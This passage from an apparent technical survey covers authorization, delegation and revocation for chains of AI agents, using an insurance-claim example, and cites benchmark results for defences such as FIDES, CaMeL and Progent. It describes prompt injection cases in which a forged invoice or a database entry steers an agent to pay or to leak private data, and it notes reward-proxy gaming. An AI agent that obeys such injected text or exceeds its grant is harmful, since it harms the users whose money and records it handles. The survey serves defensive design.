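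Such a ranking is useful because a model can notice problems that no formal rule mentions, such as an email showing that the insurer has already paid this bill. The ranking can also apply to written answers, which Progent does not check. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training makes models propose unauthorised actions less often, which leaves less for the external checks to catch. Shi and colleagues' tests suggest that the training and external checks work well together. Against a model trained to resist inserted instructions, AgentDojo attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time without Progent and 0.3% with it.

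But 4.8% is too high for payments, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.8% chance of success, 20 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough illustration. Surapani and colleagues add that nobody can verify a model's behaviour against every possible input, and that a model leaves no record of its policy decisions for an auditor to examine. Training also rewards measurable stand-ins for what developers want, so a model may learn to satisfy the measure instead of the intention.

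The Model Spec states what OpenAI is aiming for. The company says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revision, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in practice. He criticises many of its new examples for having obvious answers, which gives a model little guidance on difficult cases.

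The ranking also has a different purpose from a rule that requires every layer to permit an action. If a developer instructs the model to "always claim the full invoice amount" and the patient has set a limit of EUR 120, the developer's instruction ranks higher. A model that follows the ranking perfectly might then exceed the patient's limit, unless one of OpenAI's own boundaries protects that limit. A ranking can reduce the number of improper claims that reach the insurer, but the payment service still has to compare each amount with the patient's grant.

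## When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

Every step in a chain can pass its check and still contribute to a result that the rules were meant to prevent. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic case, in which a compiler destroyed a company's billing records without breaking any access rule.

### A compiler with two sources of authority

The compiler ran at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It belonged to a directory called SYSX, where it recorded statistics in a file called STAT. For this purpose, the operating system let it write any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, BILL, which happened to be in SYSX too:

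1. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing.
2. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write in SYSX, and it could.
3. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing data.

The operating system checked the compiler's rights because the compiler made the request, even though the compiler was writing for a user who had no right to change BILL. Checking only the user's rights would also have failed, because the compiler had to write to STAT, which users must not change. The compiler needed its own right for STAT and the user's right for the other file, but it had no way to specify in a request which right to use.

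The compiler could not simply check file names, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories and BILL was not the only sensitive file in SYSX. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its own rights and its user's, which would have stopped the request for BILL. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and not all of their rights concerned files.

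Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify an object and carry the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would supply one for the output file instead of the file's name. A user who isn't allowed to write to BILL would have no capability for writing to it, and so couldn't supply one to the compiler.

This works best if the whole system is built on capabilities. Hardy reports that in some systems that added capabilities to traditional access rules, the combined disadvantages outweighed the benefits. A capability can also be too broad. Surapani and colleagues give the example of one that covers a whole email interface.

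### Text that steers an agent

Suppose the patient's agent correctly holds one capability for the X-ray report and another for sending email. If text in an invoice leads it to email the report to a stranger, the stranger gets the report without holding either capability. Surapani and colleagues argue that confused deputies cannot arise if components can act only through references they hold. This claim seems too strong for agents, because a compiler's code determines which capability it uses for which purpose, whereas an agent decides this at run time, based partly on what it has read.

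A language model receives instructions and documents as one stream of text. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a failure of authorization. For example, an agent with permission to read an invoice might follow instructions in it without being authorized to do so. The possible damage depends on the rights the agent holds at that moment, so an agent that cannot send anything cannot leak a report, however persuasive the text is.

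Training has not solved the problem. *Bounded Agents* cites a test of 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Every model complied at least occasionally, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%.

In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out the read-only limit, and the sub-agent makes the payment with a valid credential. Restricting the sub-agent to read-only access would have prevented this. But if the user had asked the agent to *pay* the invoices, the sub-agent would have needed payment rights, and the message could still have led it to misuse them.

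### Who delegated, and what influenced the action

The two graphs described earlier, one of delegation and one of provenance, combine their inputs in opposite ways:

| | Delegation graph | Provenance graph |
|---|---|---|
| An arrow from X to Y | X granted authority to Y | Content from X influenced Y |
| Who appears in it | Anyone who granted or received authority | Anyone who wrote something that an agent read |
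| Effect of several limits or sources | Only the common part of the permissions remains | All of the sources remain |
| Typical failure | A recipient gets more authority than the giver held | Untrusted text causes an action that the grant allows |

If *A*(*y*) is the authority of component *y* and *I*(*y*) is the set of sources that influenced it, then a component *y* that receives a grant from *x* and reads content from *u* and *v* should satisfy

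*A*(*y*) ⊆ *A*(*x*), whereas *I*(*y*) ⊇ *I*(*u*) ∪ *I*(*v*).

The narrowing rule governs only the first relation. Someone who forges an invoice has received no grant for the rule to narrow. Lowering the billing helper's limit from EUR 120 to EUR 100 reduces the possible loss, but the helper still reads the forged sentence. A check before a tool call therefore needs both graphs.

### A secret revealed by two permitted queries

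Permitted steps can also add up without an attacker. Suppose an insurer lets agents look up total claims only for groups of at least ten people, so that nobody can see an individual's claims. An agent preparing a report for an employer makes two queries (the figures are invented):

1. The firm's 11 employees claimed EUR 8,400 this year.
2. The 10 employees at its main office claimed EUR 5,300.

The remaining employee must have claimed EUR 3,100. Giving each query to a different sub-agent does not prevent this, because a third agent can subtract one result from the other.

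*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) calls this problem aggregation inference. A user may be allowed to see each of the sources *d*₁ to *d*ₙ but not *f*(*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ), the result of combining them. When an agent combines the sources, *f* is a neural network that nobody has specified exactly, and the agent may choose its sources as it works. Tallam cites an attack that split requests into harmless-looking subtasks and succeeded in 71% of cases across 14 business scenarios.

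The insurer could refuse the second query because its group differs from an earlier one by fewer than ten people. It would have to check each query against earlier ones from all agents, and the employer might still know some of the figures from elsewhere. No such simple rule exists for an agent that combines a calendar, emails and location data. Tallam considers the general problem unsolved, but recommends recording which sources contributed to a result and forbidding specific combinations.

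### Two agents and one decision

Separation of duties means that no one can complete a sensitive task alone. Suppose the insurer requires one employee to prepare any payment above EUR 500 and another to approve it. Dana, a claims adjuster, has one agent prepare a payment of EUR 900 and a second agent approve it. The agents have different identities and neither holds both rights, so a check that compares only the agents allows the payment. The insurer should instead compare the people who started the two delegation chains, which would show that Dana started both.

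Now suppose the second agent works for Dana's colleague Erik. The delegation chains are separate, but Erik's agent reads only a summary that Dana's agent wrote. If a forged invoice has misled Dana's agent, the summary will probably mislead Erik's agent too, so the second approval adds little protection. The provenance graph would show this dependence. Erik's agent should at least get the confirmation of treatment directly from the hospital.

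### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and carries the label over to anything derived from it. In 1976, Dorothy Denning proposed arranging the labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least upper bound, or "join". Data derived from two sources gets the join of their labels, and the system blocks it from leaving through any exit that the data's label does not permit.

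Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents in a system called FIDES. Its confidentiality labels list who may read something. If the patient, the hospital and the insurer may read the X-ray report, and the patient and the bank may read a bank statement, then only the patient may read a text based on both:

{patient, hospital, insurer} ∩ {patient, bank} = {patient}.

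A second label records whether the data is trusted, and anything derived from an untrusted source is untrusted too. Before each tool call, ordinary code can require that any consequential action come from trusted data and that every recipient of a message have the right to read its contents.

If a simple agent reads one email from outside, all its later decisions become untrusted and it can do very little. FIDES avoids much of this by hiding data from the agent:

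1. A tool fetches an email, and each field gets a label.
2. If a field is less trusted than what the agent has read so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name.
3. The agent can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. FIDES then inserts the contents, with their label.
4. If the agent needs to know something about the contents, a second language model without any tools reads them. FIDES can restrict the answer to yes or no.
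5. Code checks the labels before every tool call.

In step 4, the agent might ask whether an email confirms the treatment. A dishonest sender can still cause a false "yes", but a one-word answer cannot contain a new instruction. The insurer must decide whether such an answer is reliable enough to justify a payment.

CaMeL, an earlier system, separates planning from reading more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model writes a short program based only on the user's request, and a second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted documents. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks that origin at every tool call. A malicious document can change a value, such as an amount, but not the plan.

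Labels do not solve the problem with the eleven employees. If both totals are labelled "employer may read", the join of their labels is also "employer may read", even though the difference between the totals is confidential. The insurer needs a separate rule for that combination.

### FIDES and CaMeL in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which they used with 97 everyday tasks and 36 attack goals. They ran the agents on GPT-4o and measured task completion without attacks:

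| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers inspected by hand and judged harmless or wrongly scored. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successful attacks on FIDES with label checks.

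The checks stopped every attack even without hidden variables, but the ordinary agent failed most office, banking and Slack tasks when the checks were on. FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with checks. With OpenAI's o1 model, the advantage was 16 points because o1 was better at working with variables. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

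The labels may have been unusually good, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company doesn't know in advance where an attack will appear. FIDES also does not stop leaks through the agent's choice of actions. For example, if the agent contacts a specialist only when a diagnosis is serious, anyone who sees the contact learns something about the diagnosis. The researchers thought preventing such leaks would be too restrictive, because once the agent had read anything confidential, it could hardly use any tool with effects that outsiders can observe.

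*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. But its protection can fail in a chain of agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attack hidden in a database. The first two agents treat the text as untrusted data, but an email agent's planning model then receives it, follows it as instructions and sends out private information. The label marking the text as untrusted has to travel with it, just as the patient's limit has to travel with the request. *SafeFlow* (2026) tracks such labels across a whole workflow of agents.

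### When labels spread to everything

A common objection to information-flow control is that labels only become more restrictive, which researchers call label creep. Each new document can remove permitted readers but never add any, so a long task may end with data that the agent cannot send to anyone.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated how sensitive labels spread among agents, without using language models. In most experiments, each task had 20 tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive data. An agent that received or relayed such data kept the sensitive label permanently. The paper measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under that label, since a strict policy might block them.

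Labels spread least when agents could contact each other directly. With five working agents and four sensitive calls per task, the share for a star with a central coordinating agent was about 5 percentage points above that of the best possible arrangement, and the share for a ring was about 3 points above. If a star's hub is an agent that remembers everything, it collects labels from everyone. This weakens the earlier argument for a star, which was that administrators can check its connections in pairs. A gateway made of ordinary code that keeps requests apart should avoid collecting labels in this way.

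Using more agents and giving only a few of them the sensitive tools also reduced the spread. But the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents, and no arrangement prevented the loss completely. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need ways to relax labels safely. They have not yet tested their results on real agents.

Confining the sensitive work can slow the spread. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a sub-agent reads the untrusted data and returns a sealed result, and the main agent's label changes only if it opens the result. Unlike the model in CaMeL, which has no tools, the sub-agent can use tools within the limits of its own label.

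Another approach is to drop the labels of inputs that did not affect the output. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs a model actually used. With an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of label creep, and no attack got past a policy that required trusted data. It had misses in 3.9% of episodes, which may be acceptable for meeting notes but probably not for medical records.

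The remaining option is to make deliberate exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes declassification, which releases specified confidential data, from endorsement, which treats untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. According to *Agent libOS* (2026), release policies can specify what is released, by whom, where and when. The hospital might let its billing software send the invoice amount, but not the diagnosis, to the insurer's claims service while a claim is open.

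These exceptions need protection too, because a manipulated model could request one. In *SafeFlow*, a language model may point out evidence for a release but cannot authorise it alone. *APPA* (2026) lets approved conversions assign a label to data whose label is unknown, but an overly permissive label can let the data past a check. Small exceptions also add up. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but 20 such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities.

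### Limits on combinations of actions

*Bounded Agents* describes a system that records the types of action in a session instead of following individual pieces of data. It compares this history with the forbidden combinations listed in the agent's scope. If reading confidential data and sending a message outside form a forbidden pair, the system refuses whichever comes second. Listing longer sequences can catch indirect routes, such as reading a document, copying it to another file and then sending the copy to a colleague.

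The paper proves that no permitted sequence can produce a forbidden outcome if three assumptions hold: the list contains a necessary pair for every forbidden outcome, the list stays fixed during the session, and the system decides on actions one at a time. This follows because the first action of a pair is already in the history when the second comes up.

This rule would also block the patient's claim, because the agent has to read an invoice and send it to the insurer. *Bounded Agents* therefore lifts the ban on a pair of actions if the task declared at the start explicitly needs both. The agent can then combine them for the rest of the session, and other checks have to stop it from sending the wrong document. The ban on longer sequences has no such exception.

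The main security test assumed that an attacker had already taken over the model. It used 609 task-attack pairs from AgentDojo and inserted the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one. Two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and ASB, tested the rules without a live model.

| Attacks | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the area | 0% |
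| AgentDojo: deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: changing things, such as calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB: disruptive attacks (200 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| ASB: stealthy attacks (200 cases) | 100% | 30.0% |

The direct-harm attacks succeeded so often because many needed only one permitted action, such as a payment to the wrong person. Forbidding combinations of actions can't stop those attacks, so the payment tool has to check the details. Removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft in InjecAgent from 0% to 39.9%, so even a small gap in the list can let many attacks through. Of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that got through, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task, and the other four exploited a missing pair.

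A separate test measured task completion on 949 combinations with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Completion fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused all risky actions. With approvals, the completion rate for office tasks fell from 96.2% to 86.7%, while the rate for travel tasks barely changed. In a comparison with Progent, no attack succeeded against either system.

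The benchmark attacks did not adapt to the system's refusals over many steps. The paper also tests its own adaptive attacks, and the system blocked 23 of 24 variants. The variant that succeeded read data in one session and sent it in another. The system does not carry action history over between sessions, so an agent with long-term memory could still complete a forbidden combination the next day.

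### Searching for dangerous combinations in advance

A company can also look for such combinations before its agents start work. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that limiting each agent's permissions is not enough, because agents can influence each other. The July 2026 model works as follows:

1. Arrange the company's resources in a tree, from the whole company down to departments, teams and individual files. The distance between two resources is *F* × 2^−(2*D*+1), where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and *F* rises from 1 to 2 with their sensitivity. Two actions on the same resource have distance zero.
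2. Find pairs of agents that can influence each other, either because one can write something that the other reads or because they can exchange messages.
3. For each pair that shares a resource, find the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. For agents that exchange messages, compare all their actions. Draw an arrow if the distance reaches a threshold that the company has chosen.
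4. Follow the arrows and look for dangerous combinations. For example, an agent may be able to influence the agent that approves its access, or the agent whose access it approves. An agent's influence may also connect two areas that the company wants to keep separate.

The model also requires the company to approve every arrow explicitly, and limits how far apart the actions within one agent's reach may be.

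Parisel works through an example of a fictional company with ten agents. One submits evidence to a queue, and another reads the evidence and decides whether to release something to the first. Each stays within its own limits, but the search flags them because the first agent can influence the second's decision. Dana's and Erik's agents have essentially the same problem.

However, the search might miss Dana and Erik themselves. In Parisel's example, the threshold is about 0.219, the distance between sensitive resources in finance and engineering. If two agents use only resources within one team at depth 3, the distance between them is at most 2 × 2⁻⁷, or about 0.016. The model would then have no arrow between them, even though the same team often prepares and approves a payment. A lower threshold would find the pair, but would also produce more arrows for people to review.

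The model also treats every message channel as two-way and ignores the order of events, so some combinations it finds may be impossible in practice. Parisel gives only the worked example and does not test how many attacks are stopped or how many tasks are completed, and the false-alarm rate in a real company is unknown. The insurer could rely less on the threshold by listing the pairs of duties that must stay separate and checking all influence between the agents that hold them, however close together they work.

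## Expiry and revocation along a chain

The checks described so far compare an action with a grant, but the grant itself may be out of date. The patient's grant lasts until 18:00 on 12 December, and several things could make it wrong before then:

- The patient's employer pays the bill, so there is nothing left to claim.
- The patient decides not to tell the insurer about the injury after all.
- The hospital takes away its agent's right to submit claims, but the billing helper still holds a grant from that agent.

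In each case the signatures are valid and the end time has not passed. Bucci's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft, calls the first case "ghost execution". Credentials and tasks have separate lifetimes, so a program may renew a token without anyone checking whether the task still needs doing.

*Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers a case in which an agent higher up the chain has become less trustworthy, for example because an attacker may control it, but nobody has revoked anything. The system then needs a rule on whether the agents further down the chain immediately lose some of their rights.

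Limits can also disappear by accident. Tallam describes a company's AI platform whose gateway was supposed to limit each user to one workspace. When the gateway failed to connect a session to the workspace, it fell back on the user's general login, and later requests reached data outside the workspace. The engineers fixed this by making such requests fail.

### When to check

Tallam compares three times at which a system can check whether authority is still valid. Here they are applied to the reimbursement:

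| Time of the check | In the reimbursement | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the workflow | The patient's agent checks the grant before contacting the hospital | A later withdrawal has no effect |
| Each access | The hospital and the insurer check before every step | The work may stop halfway, and somebody has to undo part of it |
| Before releasing results | The insurer checks before sending its decision | The work may be wasted, and an agent may already have read records or changed something |

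Tallam favours checking at each access, but regards the choice as a policy decision that depends on the organisation and its tolerance for risk. For a payment, a check is useful only if it happens before the money moves.

*Provable Authority* (2026) explains that rechecking a grant's signature and end time shows that the issuer made the grant, that nobody has altered it and that it has not expired. To learn whether somebody has revoked it, the insurer also needs a live answer or a recent signed statement. How recent it must be depends on the stakes. An hour-old answer may be good enough for telling the patient's agent that a claim has arrived, but not for paying the claim. Because such answers often pass through caches, *OpenAgenet* (2026) recommends that the result of a check include its source and the time of the observation.

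Even a live check can't remove the race between a revocation and a request sent at the same moment. Bucci accepts this, but argues that a system should refuse an action when it cannot confirm current authority. Exceptions such as emergency access to medical records need an explicit justification.

### Lifetimes, status lists and leases

The simplest way to end a grant early is to issue it for a short time and not renew it. *SoK* (2024), a survey of digital identity systems, notes that long lifetimes leave withdrawn credentials usable, while very short ones require the issuer to renew them constantly. A published status list allows earlier revocation, but someone has to maintain the list and every verifier has to check it.

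Revocation lists also go out of date. *zk-X509* (2026) reports that certificate authorities typically update theirs every 24 hours, though some Korean authorities do so only every 72 hours. If certificate holders supply the list themselves, one whose certificate has been revoked can deliberately present the previous list until it expires.

A lease is a right that lapses unless its holder keeps renewing it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent's credential works only while its parent regularly proves that it is still active. If the parent stops, all the agents below it lose their credentials within a known time. In *Token Coherence* (2026), an expiring lease frees a shared resource that a crashed agent had locked. Because leases depend on renewal, a network failure can stop agents that are doing nothing wrong.

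### Actions after revocation

Suppose an agent performs *v* actions per second with a token that lasts *T* seconds, and the service checks nothing but the expiry time. If the issuer revokes the token *s* seconds after issuing it, the agent can still perform

*v*(*T* − *s*) ≤ *vT* actions.

At ten actions a second, a token with a 300-second lifetime allows up to 3,000 actions after it is revoked. If revocation is equally likely at any moment in the token's life, the average is 1,500.

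Now suppose the token works for only *n* actions, after which the agent has to ask the issuer for a new one. If the agent has used *k* of them when the revocation comes, it can perform at most *n* − *k* more, however fast it works.

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, derives these bounds by comparing permissions with cached copies of data in a computer's memory, which also go out of date when the original changes. Parakhin simulated four methods in three scenarios, measuring time in abstract "ticks". The last three columns give the average number of unauthorised actions:

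| Method | Upper bound | Sales agent | Bank | Agent behaving abnormally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify agents of the revocation | Speed × delivery time | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Check at intervals | Speed × (interval + delivery time) | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Expiry after a fixed time | Speed × lifetime | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Limit on uses | The limit, for each permission | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

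Tallam cites Parakhin for a 120-fold reduction in unauthorised actions, a figure that comes only from the sales scenario. In that scenario, one agent performs 100 actions per tick with a token that lasts 60 ticks. Revocation comes at the very start, so the agent can perform 6,000 unauthorised actions before the token expires. A use limit of 50 reduces this 120-fold. With a token lifetime of 5 ticks, the reduction would have been only 10-fold.

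In the bank scenario, the use limit did slightly worse than expiry. The agents were much slower, and the token had only 20 of its 120 ticks left when the revocation came. In the third scenario, the reduction was 184-fold, but the token lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so the token could not expire before the simulation ended. Tallam concludes that time-based revocation is the wrong design for autonomous agents. These results support the narrower conclusion that long lifetimes are dangerous for fast agents.

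Parakhin also acknowledges several limits. The bound applies to each permission separately, so ten sub-agents with 50 uses each could perform 500 actions between them. The service that renews permissions has to be reliable. A hostile agent can choose the 50 most harmful actions. Revocation also does not erase what an agent has already read.

Smaller use limits add more overhead. If each renewal takes as long as one action, the overhead is 2% with a limit of 50 and 10% with a limit of 10. A use limit alone would also let a slow agent keep 50 unused actions for months. It seems best to combine it with a time limit, so that a token expires after *T* seconds or *n* uses, whichever comes first. The service must count the uses, because a compromised agent could stop counting. Even one wrong payment on the patient's claim is too many, so the insurer should check the grant's status immediately before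 paying.

### Revoking everything derived from a grant

If the patient withdraws the grant, the grants that the hospital's agent and the billing helper derived from it should end too. This requires a record of which grant came from which. In *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems* (Sato, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, a central registry stores the parent of every grant. When someone revokes a grant, the registry marks it and every grant derived from it as revoked in one indivisible step.

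Agents that are still running also have to stop. Sato recommends allowing at most 30 seconds for this within one network region, and revokes any session that does not acknowledge the order to stop. If a service does not consult the registry, an agent performing ten actions a second could still perform 300 actions in those 30 seconds.

A tree is the wrong record if an agent can receive the same authority from two others. Suppose the hospital's agent and a discharge agent both pass the patient's grant to the billing helper, and then the hospital's agent withdraws its delegation. The helper still has authority through the discharge agent, but a cascade that follows every branch downward would cut it off. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, instead revoke only the agents that have lost every path to the origin. If *G* is the graph of delegations and *e* the withdrawn one, these are

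reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}),

meaning all the agents that the origin could reach before the withdrawal but cannot reach after it. The system has to handle simultaneous withdrawals together. If the discharge agent withdraws its delegation at the same moment and the system examines each withdrawal separately, it finds an alternative path both times and leaves the helper authorised.

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one delegator. Their method preserved authority in all 320 shared-agent cases where a tree cascade would have revoked it by mistake. The method assumes that one surviving delegation is enough, so a task that needs approval from both delegators requires a different rule.

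*ResidualAuth* (2026) proves that storing only each agent's current path to the origin is not enough either. Suppose the patient has delegated directly to the helper and to the hospital's agent, and later withdraws both delegations. The hospital's agent then tries to delegate to the helper again. It may do so only if it has another source of authority, such as the discharge agent, and the helper's old path does not show whether it has one.

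Tokens that holders narrow by themselves make such a record harder to keep, because an agent can pass one on without telling anyone. Parakhin quotes the OpenID Foundation's view that revocation in these chains is "largely unsolved". Macaroons allow a partial remedy, because the gateway recomputes every earlier signature when it verifies a macaroon. It could therefore refuse any macaroon whose chain includes the signature that the hospital's agent received. This would cut off the agent and everyone after it without a list of recipients, although it would not preserve a second path.

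Even with a complete record, the revocation still has to reach every system that depends on the grant. If the hospital's cascade covers only its own systems, it misses an agent at the insurer that depends on the same grant. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026) notes that for a grant to end before it expires, verifiers need separate evidence that it was revoked. Liu and colleagues leave delivery of the revocation to another layer. Sato uses an existing standard for security notifications, but the insurer would have to subscribe to the notifications and act on them.

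### Refresh tokens across domains

A refresh token is a credential that a program can repeatedly exchange for new access tokens. In the cross-domain flow described earlier, the hospital's server signs a grant and the insurer's server exchanges it for an access token. If the insurer also issued a refresh token, the hospital's agent could keep obtaining access after the patient had logged out or the hospital had revoked the agent's rights.

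Schwenkschuster and colleagues therefore advise the second domain not to issue refresh tokens, but do not forbid it. When its access token expires, the agent can present the original grant again if the grant is still valid and the insurer allows reuse. Otherwise, it has to ask the hospital's server for a new grant, which the server can refuse. The advice does not apply to refresh tokens that the hospital issues to its own agent.

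Revocation can still take effect late. If the hospital revokes the agent's rights just after signing a grant, the agent can exchange the grant just before it expires. With the 60-second lifetimes mentioned earlier, the agent can keep its access for almost 120 seconds after the revocation, enough for up to 1,200 actions at ten a second.

### Half-finished work

Suppose the insurer has already placed the patient's payment in a queue when the revocation arrives. Revoking the token stops new requests, but the payment system may never look at the token again. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show that a confirmed cancellation, a stopped program and a revoked token can all leave such work able to finish. Their protocol has two main steps:

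1. A "cut" retires the original grant, so nobody can derive new authority from it.
2. A "fence" at each service that can cause an effect rejects anything that still depends on the old grant.

In a test with a simulated service, a delayed action went through in both runs that used only a cancellation, and in a run with a cut but no fence. With both the cut and the fence in place, the service rejected the action, even after a restart. If the insurer accepts the payment before its fence is in place, the payment stands, and recovering the money is a separate task.

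The protocol must have evidence from every service before it reports that the old authority has ended. If it finds work that could still take effect, it reports that work instead. If evidence is missing, it reports "indeterminate", however long the system has waited. Work that also has valid authority from another source may continue after an explicit switch to that source.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that in widely used agent frameworks, actions could still take effect after a pause, cancellation or timeout. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a command that kept running for about 30 seconds and completed its effect after the software had reported it as aborted. This happened in all three trials.

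Sato sorts interrupted work into three classes. Work is "clean" if the agent stopped at a safe point with no irreversible action outstanding, "partial" if the agent had taken irreversible actions without finishing, and "unknown" if the system cannot determine which. The system treats unknown work as partial, and nobody may use the affected records again until a person has reviewed them and someone has repaired or reversed the work.

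Resuming the task requires a new grant no wider than the old one. After a planned credential change, the operator may issue it and inform the person behind the task, by default within 300 seconds. After a suspected attack or an attempt to exceed the old grant, that person has to approve the new one.

### When the person can no longer withdraw the grant

All these mechanisms assume that someone will notice a problem and revoke the grant. A patient who has had a stroke may be unable to do so, while the agent continues to follow their last instructions. Bucci proposes that systems take account of "subject agency state", meaning how far the person can currently direct, confirm or withdraw what an agent does for them. The threat model distinguishes five states:

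| State | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Normal | Follow current instructions and accept new ones |
| Temporarily unavailable | Continue under earlier instructions |
| Impaired | Do only what the person approved in advance for this state, and hold new instructions |
| Unresponsive | Follow earlier wishes under a representative chosen in advance |
| Permanently incapacitated | Act under the designated legal authority, guided by the person's earlier wishes |

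The last state requires a qualified determination. Powers of attorney and guardianship already cover these situations in law, but they do not specify when a payment system should start accepting instructions from the representative. Bucci wants people to state their wishes for each state in advance and systems to record every change of state. The check applies to every person in the chain, so it would also cover a hospital employee who approved the claim and then fell ill. Authority can also pass from the representative to the person represented, as when a child becomes old enough to take over from a parent.

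The hardest part is determining the person's state. Bucci suggests using signs such as whether the person responds and whether their behaviour has changed, but leaves open who has the authority to decide. A patient on a long hike may look unresponsive, and a relative who wants control of the money could try to make the patient appear impaired. Collecting these signs also requires monitoring people closely.

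Stopping everything when in doubt can also hurt the patient, because someone in intensive care still needs their rent and insurance premiums paid. The patient could approve such routine payments in advance and require a representative's consent for anything new. The EUR 120 claim could then go ahead, since the money would still go to the patient's own account, but a request to change that account would have to wait for the representative's consent.

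## Records, contracts and legal responsibility

Sometimes nobody notices that a limit has failed until the money has been paid. Suppose the insurer actually pays the EUR 9,000 that the hospital's agent obtained in the earlier experiment by raising the maximum and signing the altered request with genuine keys. An investigator then has to find out where the amount changed from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000, and somebody has to bear the loss.

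### What a record has to contain

The insurer's log might show only that the hospital's agent submitted a claim for EUR 9,000, that the signature was valid and that the payment went through. That record is accurate, but it would be the same whether the patient had asked for EUR 9,000 or the patient's agent had misread the invoice. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu argue that naming only the immediate actor is not enough to trace an action to a person or institution. They want logs to record both the action and the basis of authority for it.

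A log can record the wrong last caller if an agent signs in with a person's credentials, a practice that the OpenID Foundation (2026) criticised in its comments to NIST.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents went wrong. The proposal uses four types of record, shown here for the reimbursement:

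| Record | What it captures | In the reimbursement |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, answers, approvals and refusals | The patient approves a claim of up to EUR 120 |
| Delegation | Giver, recipient, scope and constraints | The patient's agent lets the hospital's agent forward one claim |
| Authorization transition | The old and new permissions, and who or what caused the change | The grant takes effect, and later expires |
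| Action | An operation, recorded where it took effect | The insurer pays EUR 9,000 |

Every record contains an identifier for the whole task and a reference to the previous event. An auditor can therefore start from the payment and follow the references back to the patient's approval. Replaying the authorization transitions in order shows which permissions were in force at any time, including when the payment was made.

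At each hop, the records should together show the chain so far, the authority received, the input, the decision and the result. For the EUR 9,000 payment, honest records would look like this:

| | Patient's agent | Hospital's agent | Insurer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain so far | Patient | Patient, patient's agent | Patient, patient's agent, hospital's agent |
| Authority received | Up to EUR 120 | Up to EUR 120 | Up to EUR 9,000 |
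| Input | Invoice H-2291 | Request and treatment record | Claim and confirmation of treatment |
| Decision | Request a claim | Confirm the treatment and forward the claim | Accept, because all checks passed |
| Result | Request sent, limit EUR 120 | Claim sent, limit EUR 9,000 | EUR 9,000 paid |

The limit changed inside the hospital's agent. The input matters because a forged invoice could have misled an honest agent. The decision should identify the rule the system applied. Bucci and Lu also want a record of any exception, such as a delegation that a receiver accepted even though it did not meet every policy.

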